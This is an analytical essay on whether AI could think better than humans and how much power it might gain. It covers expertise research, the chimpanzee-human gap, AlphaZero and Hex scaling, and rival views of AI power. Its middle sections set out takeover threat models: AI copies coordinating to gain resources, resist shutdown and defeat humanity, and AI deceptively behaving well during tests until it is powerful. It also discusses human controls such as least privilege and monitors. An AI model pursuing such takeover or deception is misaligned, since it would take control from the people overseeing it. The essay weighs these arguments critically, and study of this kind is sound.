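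The frames also fit many simpler theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than anything in the picture, so Occam's razor counts against it. Physicists ruled out the alternatives with experiments designed for the purpose, such as Henry Cavendish's measurement of the pull between heavy balls shielded from the wind. titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that the pictures were computer graphics made with software that contained no law of gravitation. An AI that confidently deduced Newton's law from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

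This refutes the claim if "under consideration" means that the AI would have good reason to believe general relativity. The claim could still be true if it means only that the theory would be one entry on a very long list, but an AI could do little with such a list until it had more data. titotal accepts that an AI could derive the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the results of the same experiments. The disagreement is therefore about how much can be learned from a given set of observations, not about whether people learn all of it.

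A machine can also learn from little data because its designer has already built in most of the answer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* warns that a designer can build in 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then be impressed when the machine finds the last one. People who learn from a single example may similarly be relying on what evolution and experience have already given them.

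### What experts have that novices lack

Human experts learn much more from a glance at a situation than novices do. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews the research on how they do this. The main finding is that experts have better mental representations, which let them see what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next. Novices reason carefully through their options but often still do badly, because they don't know which facts are relevant.

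In the psychologist Gary Klein's model, a firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows at once what to aim for, what to watch and what would signal trouble. If the situation is unfamiliar, she runs a mental simulation. She might imagine attaching a rescue harness at different points on a trapped person's body and reject the ones that would injure him. She uses her experience to choose which options to simulate, much as the selective chess program selects five moves to examine.

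Experts acquire these representations through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters find out quickly whether they were right, and they become very good. Parole officers and clinical psychologists often don't, and a comparison of professions that Sotala cites lists them among those whose experts perform badly. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the field has stable regularities and the expert has had a real chance to learn them. An AI would need the same conditions, and running more copies of it would not improve its judgement if none of them learned the outcomes.

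So expertise is partly a data advantage, because the firefighter's quick judgement draws on years of cases. The better evidence for a separate quality advantage comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch, and the organisers scored them from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for always guessing 50 per cent. At the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. They had no special knowledge of most of the topics, yet they did better than professional analysts with access to classified information. One of their main techniques was to break a question into the events that would have to happen for the answer to be yes. The tournament did not control for effort, so some of their lead may have come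 from thinking for longer.

Sotala expects AI to develop representations roughly like those of human experts, reasoning that experts have found the smallest set of cues that tells them what to do. If experts' representations are close to optimal, an AI has little room to improve on them in fields with good feedback. But the smallest sufficient set of cues is best for a mind that can attend to only a few things at once. A radiologist may do well to look for five signs of a tumour, but a program that can weigh five hundred faint signs together need not be limited to so few.

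### From chimpanzees to humans

The most familiar argument for a large quality advantage compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages split some six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same basic parts. Yet humans have landed on the moon, while chimpanzees have not come close to farming. If such a modest change in the brain had such large effects, a further change of similar size in an AI might put it as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, calling the gap between us and chimpanzees qualitative and arguing that a similar one could open between AI and us.

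The usual reply is that no one person's intelligence was enough to get humans to the moon. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our species owes its success mainly to culture, meaning the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another and add to over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian interior in 1861. Local Aboriginal people had learned over many generations how to prepare a fern called nardoo so that it was safe to eat. The explorers could not work out the full preparation in a few weeks, so they ate nardoo without it and grew steadily weaker.

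In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young for schooling to have had much effect. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a person's gaze.

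The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right on the physical tests, but on the social tests the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that a general advantage in intelligence would have shown up on both kinds of test.

The study is good evidence that social learning develops early and distinguishes humans from other apes. It is weaker evidence about adults, because the human brain keeps growing for years after age two and a half, and no amount of teaching enables a grown chimpanzee to do algebra. The apes also had to read cues from another species, the human experimenters. Even if culture explains most of the gap, some change in our ancestors' brains made that much culture possible, and that change improved how they learned.

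If better individual reasoning separates us from chimpanzees, the comparison supports the idea that a modest improvement in an AI's design could produce another leap. If culture separates us from them, the leap came from pooling knowledge, which is closer to an advantage in data and collective work. That would offer little reassurance, because AI systems start with much of our written culture and can share what they learn in ways that we can't. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually evolve much faster than ours, because people have to put what they know into words and then reconstruct it from them. But an AI that started with our culture would already have most of the benefit that chimpanzees lack, so to get a comparable lead over us, it would have to add a great deal of knowledge of its own, some of which would require experiments.

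### Slow communication and abstraction

Squeezing thoughts into words may also have shaped how people think. Neil Lawrence's argument, which appears in the list of digital advantages as a possible drawback of high bandwidth, uses a quantity he calls the embodiment factor. Genewein and colleagues define it as a mind's internal processing capacity divided by the rate at which it takes in and gives out information. The factor is high for people, because we think far more than we can say, and low for computers, which can transmit results nearly as fast as they produce them.

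A high factor forces a speaker to be selective. A doctor handing over a patient can't pass on every reading and impression from a twelve-hour shift. She says "probably sepsis", and her colleague fills in the rest. This works only if they share the concept and she has a good idea of what he already knows. According to Lawrence, people developed abstractions because they had to be selective in this way, and they also use those abstractions to plan and predict. Two machines could copy the whole record instead.

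Limited storage can also force a mind to simplify, no matter how fast it communicates. A language model has to predict trillions of tokens with a limited number of parameters, so it can't store all of its training text and has to find regularities that cover many cases. Genewein and colleagues describe this training as a limited approximation of ideal compression.

The resulting abstractions may still be finer than ours. A model might have several dozen internal categories for sepsis instead of one, and each might predict a slightly different course of the illness. This would be an advantage in quality of thinking if it led to better treatment from the same readings. But doctors would find the model harder to follow, and the finer categories might fail in a new situation where a cruder human concept still worked.

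### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of better thinking is mistaken. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence is many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale, rather than one quantity. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

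He is right that a single score needs weights for different abilities. The Legg-Hutter measure depends on such weights, and changing them can change the ranking. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, because we can compare a system with people one task at a time. For example, humans outperform squirrels at most things, even though squirrels are better at remembering acorns.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far more capable than chimpanzees. An AI could likewise have odd weaknesses and still greatly surpass us overall.

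Kelly also argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. This constrains any system with fixed resources, but a generalist with more resources can beat a specialist with fewer. One system can also contain many specialists and pass each problem to the right one, as a hospital does. Kelly grants that combinations of machine minds will exceed us in many dimensions, though he doubts that any one entity will do everything better than we do.

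Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, not merely a faster version of ours, and he believes their strangeness will be their main benefit. If one of these passed the equal-thinking test on some problem, it would have a quality advantage there, even if Kelly preferred to call it different rather than smarter.

Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence, given that everything else in the physical world has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that limits exist but see no reason for AI to hit one near the human range, because brains have limitations that machines lack, such as having to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy from a few meals a day. Those requirements don't determine how well it is possible to think.

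## Two views on how much power intelligence gives

Even if brains are far from the limits of good thinking, a better thinker would not necessarily overpower us, and a machine that thought no better than people do could still be dangerous. Some writers believe that AIs of ordinary human ability could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Others expect even very capable systems to gain little power as long as people control what those systems are allowed to do.

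### Power through numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the first position in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether they would want to, and simply supposes that AI systems coordinate with one another to overthrow us. His argument then runs as follows:

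1. Developers build an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so its developer can run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their number could reach billions.
4. Each copy may be as skilled as a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so their economy could become at least as large as ours.
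5. They secure enough property and computers that people can't shut them all down.
6. A population with human skills that rivals humanity in numbers and resources could defeat it.

For the second step, Karnofsky uses a framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train the AI and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run one copy. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. These figures are for an AI that arrives around 2036, and Karnofsky says a later date would mean more copies.

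The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run each copy. If training took only 10<sup>27</sup> operations and each copy needed the same amount of computation to run, the developer would get 300,000 copies, about the workforce of a very large company. The argument would then depend mainly on the third step, in which the population of copies grows by earning money and improving its own efficiency.

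Counting copies also assumes that each one adds as much as the last. The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes this for AI research in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He finds that extra agents get through many problems faster but help much less with harder ones. If output grows as the number of copies raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many copies; if the power is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. In the second case, 300 million copies would achieve only about seven times as much as one. But earning money and writing software consist largely of separate jobs, and a million workers can do about a million times as many of these as one worker. Naam's evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the copies would invent something extraordinary than to doubt that they could do more work than humans.

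A common objection is that these AIs would have no bodies. Karnofsky replies that they could recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. But unlike people on another planet, who would have their own food and energy, AIs in data centres depend on electricity and chips that people supply. Until the AIs could replace those supplies, they would not survive the destruction of human society.

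Another objection is that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs coordinate against us, only the total numbers and resources on each side matter. This is true, but he assumes the coordination. If AIs from rival developers served their owners or had conflicting goals, billions of them could be as divided as we are. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough, because civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

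### Smith's bet on present AI

The economics blogger Noah Smith went further in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published in March 2026. He bet that the AI of the time could defeat humans and take control of Earth if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the entire chain that produces AI. He admitted he might be wrong, but doubted he would still be wrong three or four years later.

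Smith argues that humans dominate other animals without being better at everything, and that an AI could likewise take over the world without being any wiser than humans. He thinks current AI combines roughly human-level language and pattern recognition with a computer's memory and speed. Its judgement may never be much better than that of the most thoughtful people, he thinks, because humans may already be close to the maximum. He writes that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to get lunch.

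Smith offers this as an aside and does not work out how the takeover would go. Most of the AI's power in his scenario also comes from his conditions. The chain that produces AI includes mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres, and an AI that ran all of these with robots would already control a large part of the world's industry. It would no longer need human supplies, which removes the weakness in Karnofsky's comparison with another planet. But the bet is mainly about what could happen after people had handed over that industry, so it is little evidence of how much power the AI's thinking gives it now. Smith advises considering restrictions on at least one of the three conditions.

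### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view, in which access to the world is central. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, is a tool that can transform society over decades and remain under human control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. This is broader than strategic power, since a farmer who irrigates a desert has power in their sense even if nobody resists.

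They point out that people today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but, unlike them, can change the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, so they conclude that humans are powerful because of technology rather than intelligence. They treat AI as another of these tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the usual fear about superintelligence into two steps, from growing capabilities to more power, and from more power to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent AI from gaining dangerous power.

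They would do this largely with methods engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. For example, an AI that orders a hospital's supplies could place orders up to a fixed limit but could not move money between the hospital's accounts. Circuit breakers stop a system that crosses a safety threshold, and auditors and monitors look for problems the limits don't prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI in minor roles before trusting it with important decisions.

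An AI that behaved well until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to detect it. They also expect market forces to favour human control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. This argument gets weaker as AI improves, because if a system almost never made mistakes, a company would save money by removing human checks, and its competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

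The essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is a large omission in assessing strategic power, since armed force is the most obvious way to overcome resistance.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI will advance that much and still reject his conclusion, because they think AI's effects depend on how people deploy it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that organisations adopt AI slowly in areas where safety matters, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

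### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They grant that chess is an exception, since a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they think human slowness matters in few real-world tasks, and that people can build narrow automatic tools for those, as they have for controlling nuclear reactors.

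They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest excludes many of the usual experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one set of tests in which people only said whether they believed a claim, or could give a £20 bonus to charity. An AI that beat human persuaders at such tasks would not refute the prediction, because people often change their minds or give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. It is unclear, for example, whether the prediction would have failed if a chatbot won someone over only because it kept arguing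 for hours after a person would have given up.

Their reason is that some error can't be eliminated. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know in advance, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. On the scale from Tetlock's forecasting tournament, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.42 and one who says 60 per cent can expect 0.44. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect to beat 0.42. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. The superforecasters' large lead over other participants shows that most people are not close to the limit in forecasting, but it doesn't show how much better than the best teams a forecaster could be.

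Karnofsky's argument could succeed even if the prediction is right, because his AIs need only human-level skills and a large enough population. If the prediction is wrong, an AI could forecast elections brilliantly and still have little power because its owners only let it publish forecasts.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Others expect a superhuman AI to have limited power because each increase in intelligence may achieve less than the last. Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) quotes an early version of this argument. Hanania, a political commentator, asks how the United States could bring democracy to China. He expects someone with an IQ of 120 to give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. This may be right about China, but an AI seeking power could choose problems where extra intelligence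 might help more, such as finding flaws in banking software.

In a July 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith noted that an AI had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, unresolved for 87 years, yet daily life seemed to have changed little. People still commuted and collected their salaries, employment had not been disrupted much, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Smith wondered whether this was because intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

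He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, improving intelligence is like "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

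Smith adds that limited data would hold back even a perfect mind. Chaos makes this worse, because small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error grew tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only three days. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. It can therefore achieve a lot in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but much less in complex systems.

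The history of flight supports Sosin's point. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion piece from September 2026, notes that Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac because its design did not work at full size. The Wrights succeeded after testing up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

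The unchanged economy is weaker evidence. Smith reports that the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, and slow adoption would look much the same in the statistics as diminishing returns to intelligence. He does not claim to have settled the matter. In the rest of the essay, which Asia Times republished in full, he gives three reasons why AI could still make the economy much more productive:

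- Companies can build more data centres and robots whenever they choose to invest in them, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates.
- AI could speed up the learning of know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. The skill is spread over many employees, each with different tricks, and rivals can't steal it as they would a blueprint. An AI that received data from sensors all over a factory might find such tricks much faster.
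- AI may be able to use what Smith calls "cloud laws", which are regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Human language seems to follow laws of this kind, and economies or turbulent air might too.

Smith says that none of these depends on AI being smarter than an individual human. That is clearly true of the first but more doubtful for the third. If a person with the same data and unlimited time still could not grasp the law, the AI would have a quality advantage on the equal-thinking test.

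His two essays are compatible, because in March he based the AI's power on robots, autonomy and a supply chain rather than on better judgement. Later in 2026, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argued that steady progress might be as dangerous as a sudden leap.

### The case for strategy and invention

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the quality of an AI's thinking to matter far more. In Karnofsky's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, a superintelligence might design still better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people and quickly become rich. It would plan better than any human and would not attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop. It might also invent weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to overpower armies. Such an AI would not need a population of billions, because its inventions would make up for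 its small numbers.

This requires inventions that are both cheap enough to build in secret and powerful enough to be decisive, and the atomic bomb was not one of them. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, cited in News India Times, the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Some 80 per cent went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to make the bomb but could not have made it alone. This example shows that knowing how to make something can be a small part of making it, though not that every decisive weapon needs so much industry.

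Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors as one of many groups that dominated others through fairly small leads in science, technology and planning, without having very different brains. In Mexico, the Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed many of their opponents. The example still shows that a lead can turn into domination when the other side can't copy it in time. But the lead was in technology and organisation, which Narayanan and Kapoor say are the source of power. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people could use an AI's inventions or the AI would keep them for itself.

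Yudkowsky and Soares add that small advantages can compound quickly. An AI that won 52 per cent of even-money bets would hardly seem better than its rivals on any single bet, but after 10,000 one-dollar bets it could expect to be $400 ahead, about four times the typical swing from luck. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, an AI could still grow rich from a small edge that it used often enough.

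| View | What the advantage is | What it says about power | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Huge numbers of copies with human-level skills | Enough to defeat humanity if the AIs coordinate | Large groups of human-level AIs, with money and freedom to act, fail to gain resources without human help |
| Smith, March 2026 | Human-level language and pattern recognition with a computer's memory and speed | Enough for control of Earth, given autonomy, robots and an automated supply chain | AIs with all three still depend on people to keep their industry running |
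| Narayanan and Kapoor | Growing capabilities, which people can also use as tools | Limited as long as people control what AI can do | AI clearly beats trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections, or gains power despite ordinary controls |
| Smith, July 2026 | Copying, speed and handling of data, with perhaps little gain in judgement | Large economic gains, but perhaps no godlike lead over people | Smarter systems keep making large gains on complex problems without more data |
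| Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares | Better strategy and invention, as well as speed and copying | Decisive, even from a small start | AIs that plan and invent far better than people still lose to them in realistic contests |

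## Can speed and data replace better thinking? Evidence from games and mathematics

Karnofsky's argument depends only on there being many AIs, while Bostrom's depends on an AI that plans better than we do. These two dangers are less distinct if enough data, speed or copying can replace better judgement. In most fields this is hard to test, because a capable system has several advantages at once. Board games are an exception because programmers can choose which games a program learns from and how many positions it examines before each move, and the score shows who played better.

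### Learning Go without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from records of games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that the program started from random play, improved by playing against itself, and after three days of training beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

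The training is a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also forecasts who will win.
2. The program uses these first impressions to guide a search. It follows the promising moves several turns ahead and plays the one that holds up best.
3. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its first impressions move closer to what the search chose, and its forecasts closer to the actual result.
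4. The improved network guides the search in the next game.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the penalty that this training lowers. They state it for AlphaZero, a later program that applies the same loop to several games. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, it is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub>

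Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's forecast of that result. For each move *a*, *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability the network gave it before the search and *π*<sub>*a*</sub> is its probability after the search. The second part works like a language model's penalty for the next token, except that it trains the network to predict which move the search will choose.

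AlphaGo Zero's developers tested how good these guesses had become by having the network play with the search switched off. They used Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead can expect to win about ten games for every one it loses. The network alone was already very good, with a rating of 3,055. The 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion, rated 3,144. Switching on AlphaGo Zero's own search added more than 2,000 points, for a rating of 5,185.

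AlphaGo Zero learned from a great deal of data, but it made that data itself by playing about five million games in three days, so its strength didn't come from reading more human games than any person could. It could generate data this way because the rules of Go are exact and a computer can tell who has won, whereas nobody can run five million elections or clinical trials in three days to see how they end.

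### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's best-known opponent was the chess program Stockfish, a former computer world champion. Stockfish at that time combined an extremely fast search with hand-written rules for judging positions by features such as king safety and pawn structure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a match of 1,000 games in which AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

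This was largely a win for judgement over speed, but Stockfish also searched selectively. ChessBase's *The future is here*, a report on an earlier match between the two programs, estimates that Stockfish would search roughly eight moves less deep if it ran 900 times slower. That implies that each extra move of depth multiplied its work by only about 2.3 (2.3 to the eighth power is close to 900), whereas an exhaustive search would multiply it by about 35. So the match was between two methods of deciding which moves to ignore, one written by people and one learned from self-play.

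The thousandfold difference also counts only positions, and AlphaZero did far more computing on each one. ChessBase describes Stockfish's computer as running nearly 900 times faster, but that figure compares positions per second. AlphaZero's machine had four of Google's first specialised AI chips, each with a peak of 92 trillion simple operations a second, which allows up to six billion operations per position. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, each handling well over a million positions a second, which left only a couple of thousand clock ticks per position. If a core does a few operations per tick, AlphaZero did hundreds of times more arithmetic per second than Stockfish.

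Whether AlphaZero beat Stockfish with less thinking therefore depends on how thinking is measured. In further games, AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish and won even with a tenth as much. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* takes these games as a sign of a much more efficient search. AlphaZero did find better moves while searching fewer positions and using less time, but it still performed far more arithmetic, and we can't tell from the match who would have won without that advantage.

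People are more selective than either program. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat. AlphaZero looks at tens of thousands, and a grandmaster with time to look at that many might play much better, so AlphaZero's superiority over people does not by itself prove a quality advantage. But if we count arithmetic operations instead of positions, and accept Erdil's rough figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain, the grandmaster's brain was doing more than AlphaZero's four chips. Much of a brain's work has nothing to do with chess, which is another reason to distrust the comparison.

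### Judgement as stored search

AlphaZero developed its good judgement through training. Silver and colleagues report that it played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on 5,000 chips. A professional who played 20 games a day for thirty years would play about 220,000, so AlphaZero played about 200 times as many. It also simulated 800 lines of play before every move in those training games. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, that makes about 3.5 trillion positions during training.

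So when AlphaZero immediately rejects a bad move, it is using what it learned from an enormous earlier search. One program can also learn from another's search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead, to evaluate the positions from ten million human games, and trained a network to predict those evaluations. The network looked no moves ahead when it played, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

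This is good evidence for the view that advantages in thinking come down to quantity, but quantity wasn't enough by itself. Stockfish could examine 3.5 trillion positions in about 16 hours, and afterward it would judge positions exactly as before. AlphaZero improved because it had a method for keeping what its searches found in a form that applied to new positions. Someone had to invent that method, and running the older kind of program for longer would not have produced it.

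Knowing that AlphaZero's judgement was once computation doesn't help its opponent, but it is very useful for predicting where AI will gain good judgement next. If such judgement usually comes from stored search, we should expect it first in fields where a program can make millions of attempts and learn quickly and reliably which ones succeeded.

### An exchange rate between training and thinking

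If earlier computing turns into judgement, it should be possible to measure how much judgement a given amount of computing produces. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions at various stages. He then had the versions play one another, varying how far each one searched.

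On the largest board, ten times as much computing in training allowed a program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computing per move. At that rate, a hundred times as much training would cut the computing per move by a factor of 225. A poorly trained program can also keep up with a well-trained one if it searches for long enough, but it has to do the extra searching on every move of every game, while the extra training happens only once. The saving is limited, because a program that already chooses its moves without searching has no search left to cut.

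Jones found that a Hex player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. He points out that a simple contest gives the same result. If one player draws 100 random numbers, the other draws 200, and the highest number wins, then each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins with probability 200/300, or two thirds. Jones suggests that skill at Hex might similarly consist of a pool of strategies whose size depends on computing power, though he says the similar results could be a coincidence.

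He also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key insight. He found none, and strength rose smoothly with computing power, as one would expect if strength consisted of many small pieces of knowledge. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers later found similar patterns in Connect Four and in Pentago, another board game.

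These results support the claim that quantity can replace quality, at least within one family of programs. But the computing needed rises steeply with the difficulty of the problem. Adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued up to 19 by 19, the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would need about 280 million times as much computing as at 9 by 9. Because all of Jones's programs learned in the same way, his exchange rate doesn't show how much computing a better way of learning would save.

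### Fifty thousand players against one

Using more people is another possible substitute for better judgement. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player of the time, played one game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they had a day to choose each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

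The crowd did far better than people expected. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a team of internet voters. This time the organisers recruited four young players to recommend moves and gave the team a forum for discussion. One of the four, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of possible continuations and added other people's suggestions and refutations to it, so the team didn't have to check the same lines repeatedly. The tree also gave voters a detailed argument for each of her recommendations, and they followed every one from the 10th move to the 50th.

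After the 50th move the World Team could still have drawn, as computers later proved by working backwards from every possible ending. It made its losing mistake on the 54th. One adviser, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have kept the draw, but the team couldn't tell that it was right. The voters chose the pawn move Krush recommended, which loses against best play.

Groups often have difficulty choosing well among ideas. A larger group can produce more ideas and check more lines, but it still has to choose, and a vote is only as good as the voters' understanding or their choice of whom to trust. This difficulty disappears when anyone can verify an answer, because one member who finds it can convince the rest.

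One game is limited evidence, particularly as this one didn't simply pit weak players against a strong one. The World Team had help from Russian grandmasters and chess programs, and Kasparov consulted two colleagues. A collective of AI copies would also have both advantages and disadvantages compared with the World Team. The copies could share an analysis immediately and in full, without anyone having to compile it. But if they were all the same program, they might all misjudge the same pawn move, and a million votes for it would carry little more information than one.

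### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero's judgement may include ideas that people lack but could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from the program and teach them to four grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. They compared the numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those along lines it rejected, and looked for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers, that consistently separated the two. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

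Schut and colleagues next tested whether each candidate concept could help another player. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped another 27 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not express them better than human games did.

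Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

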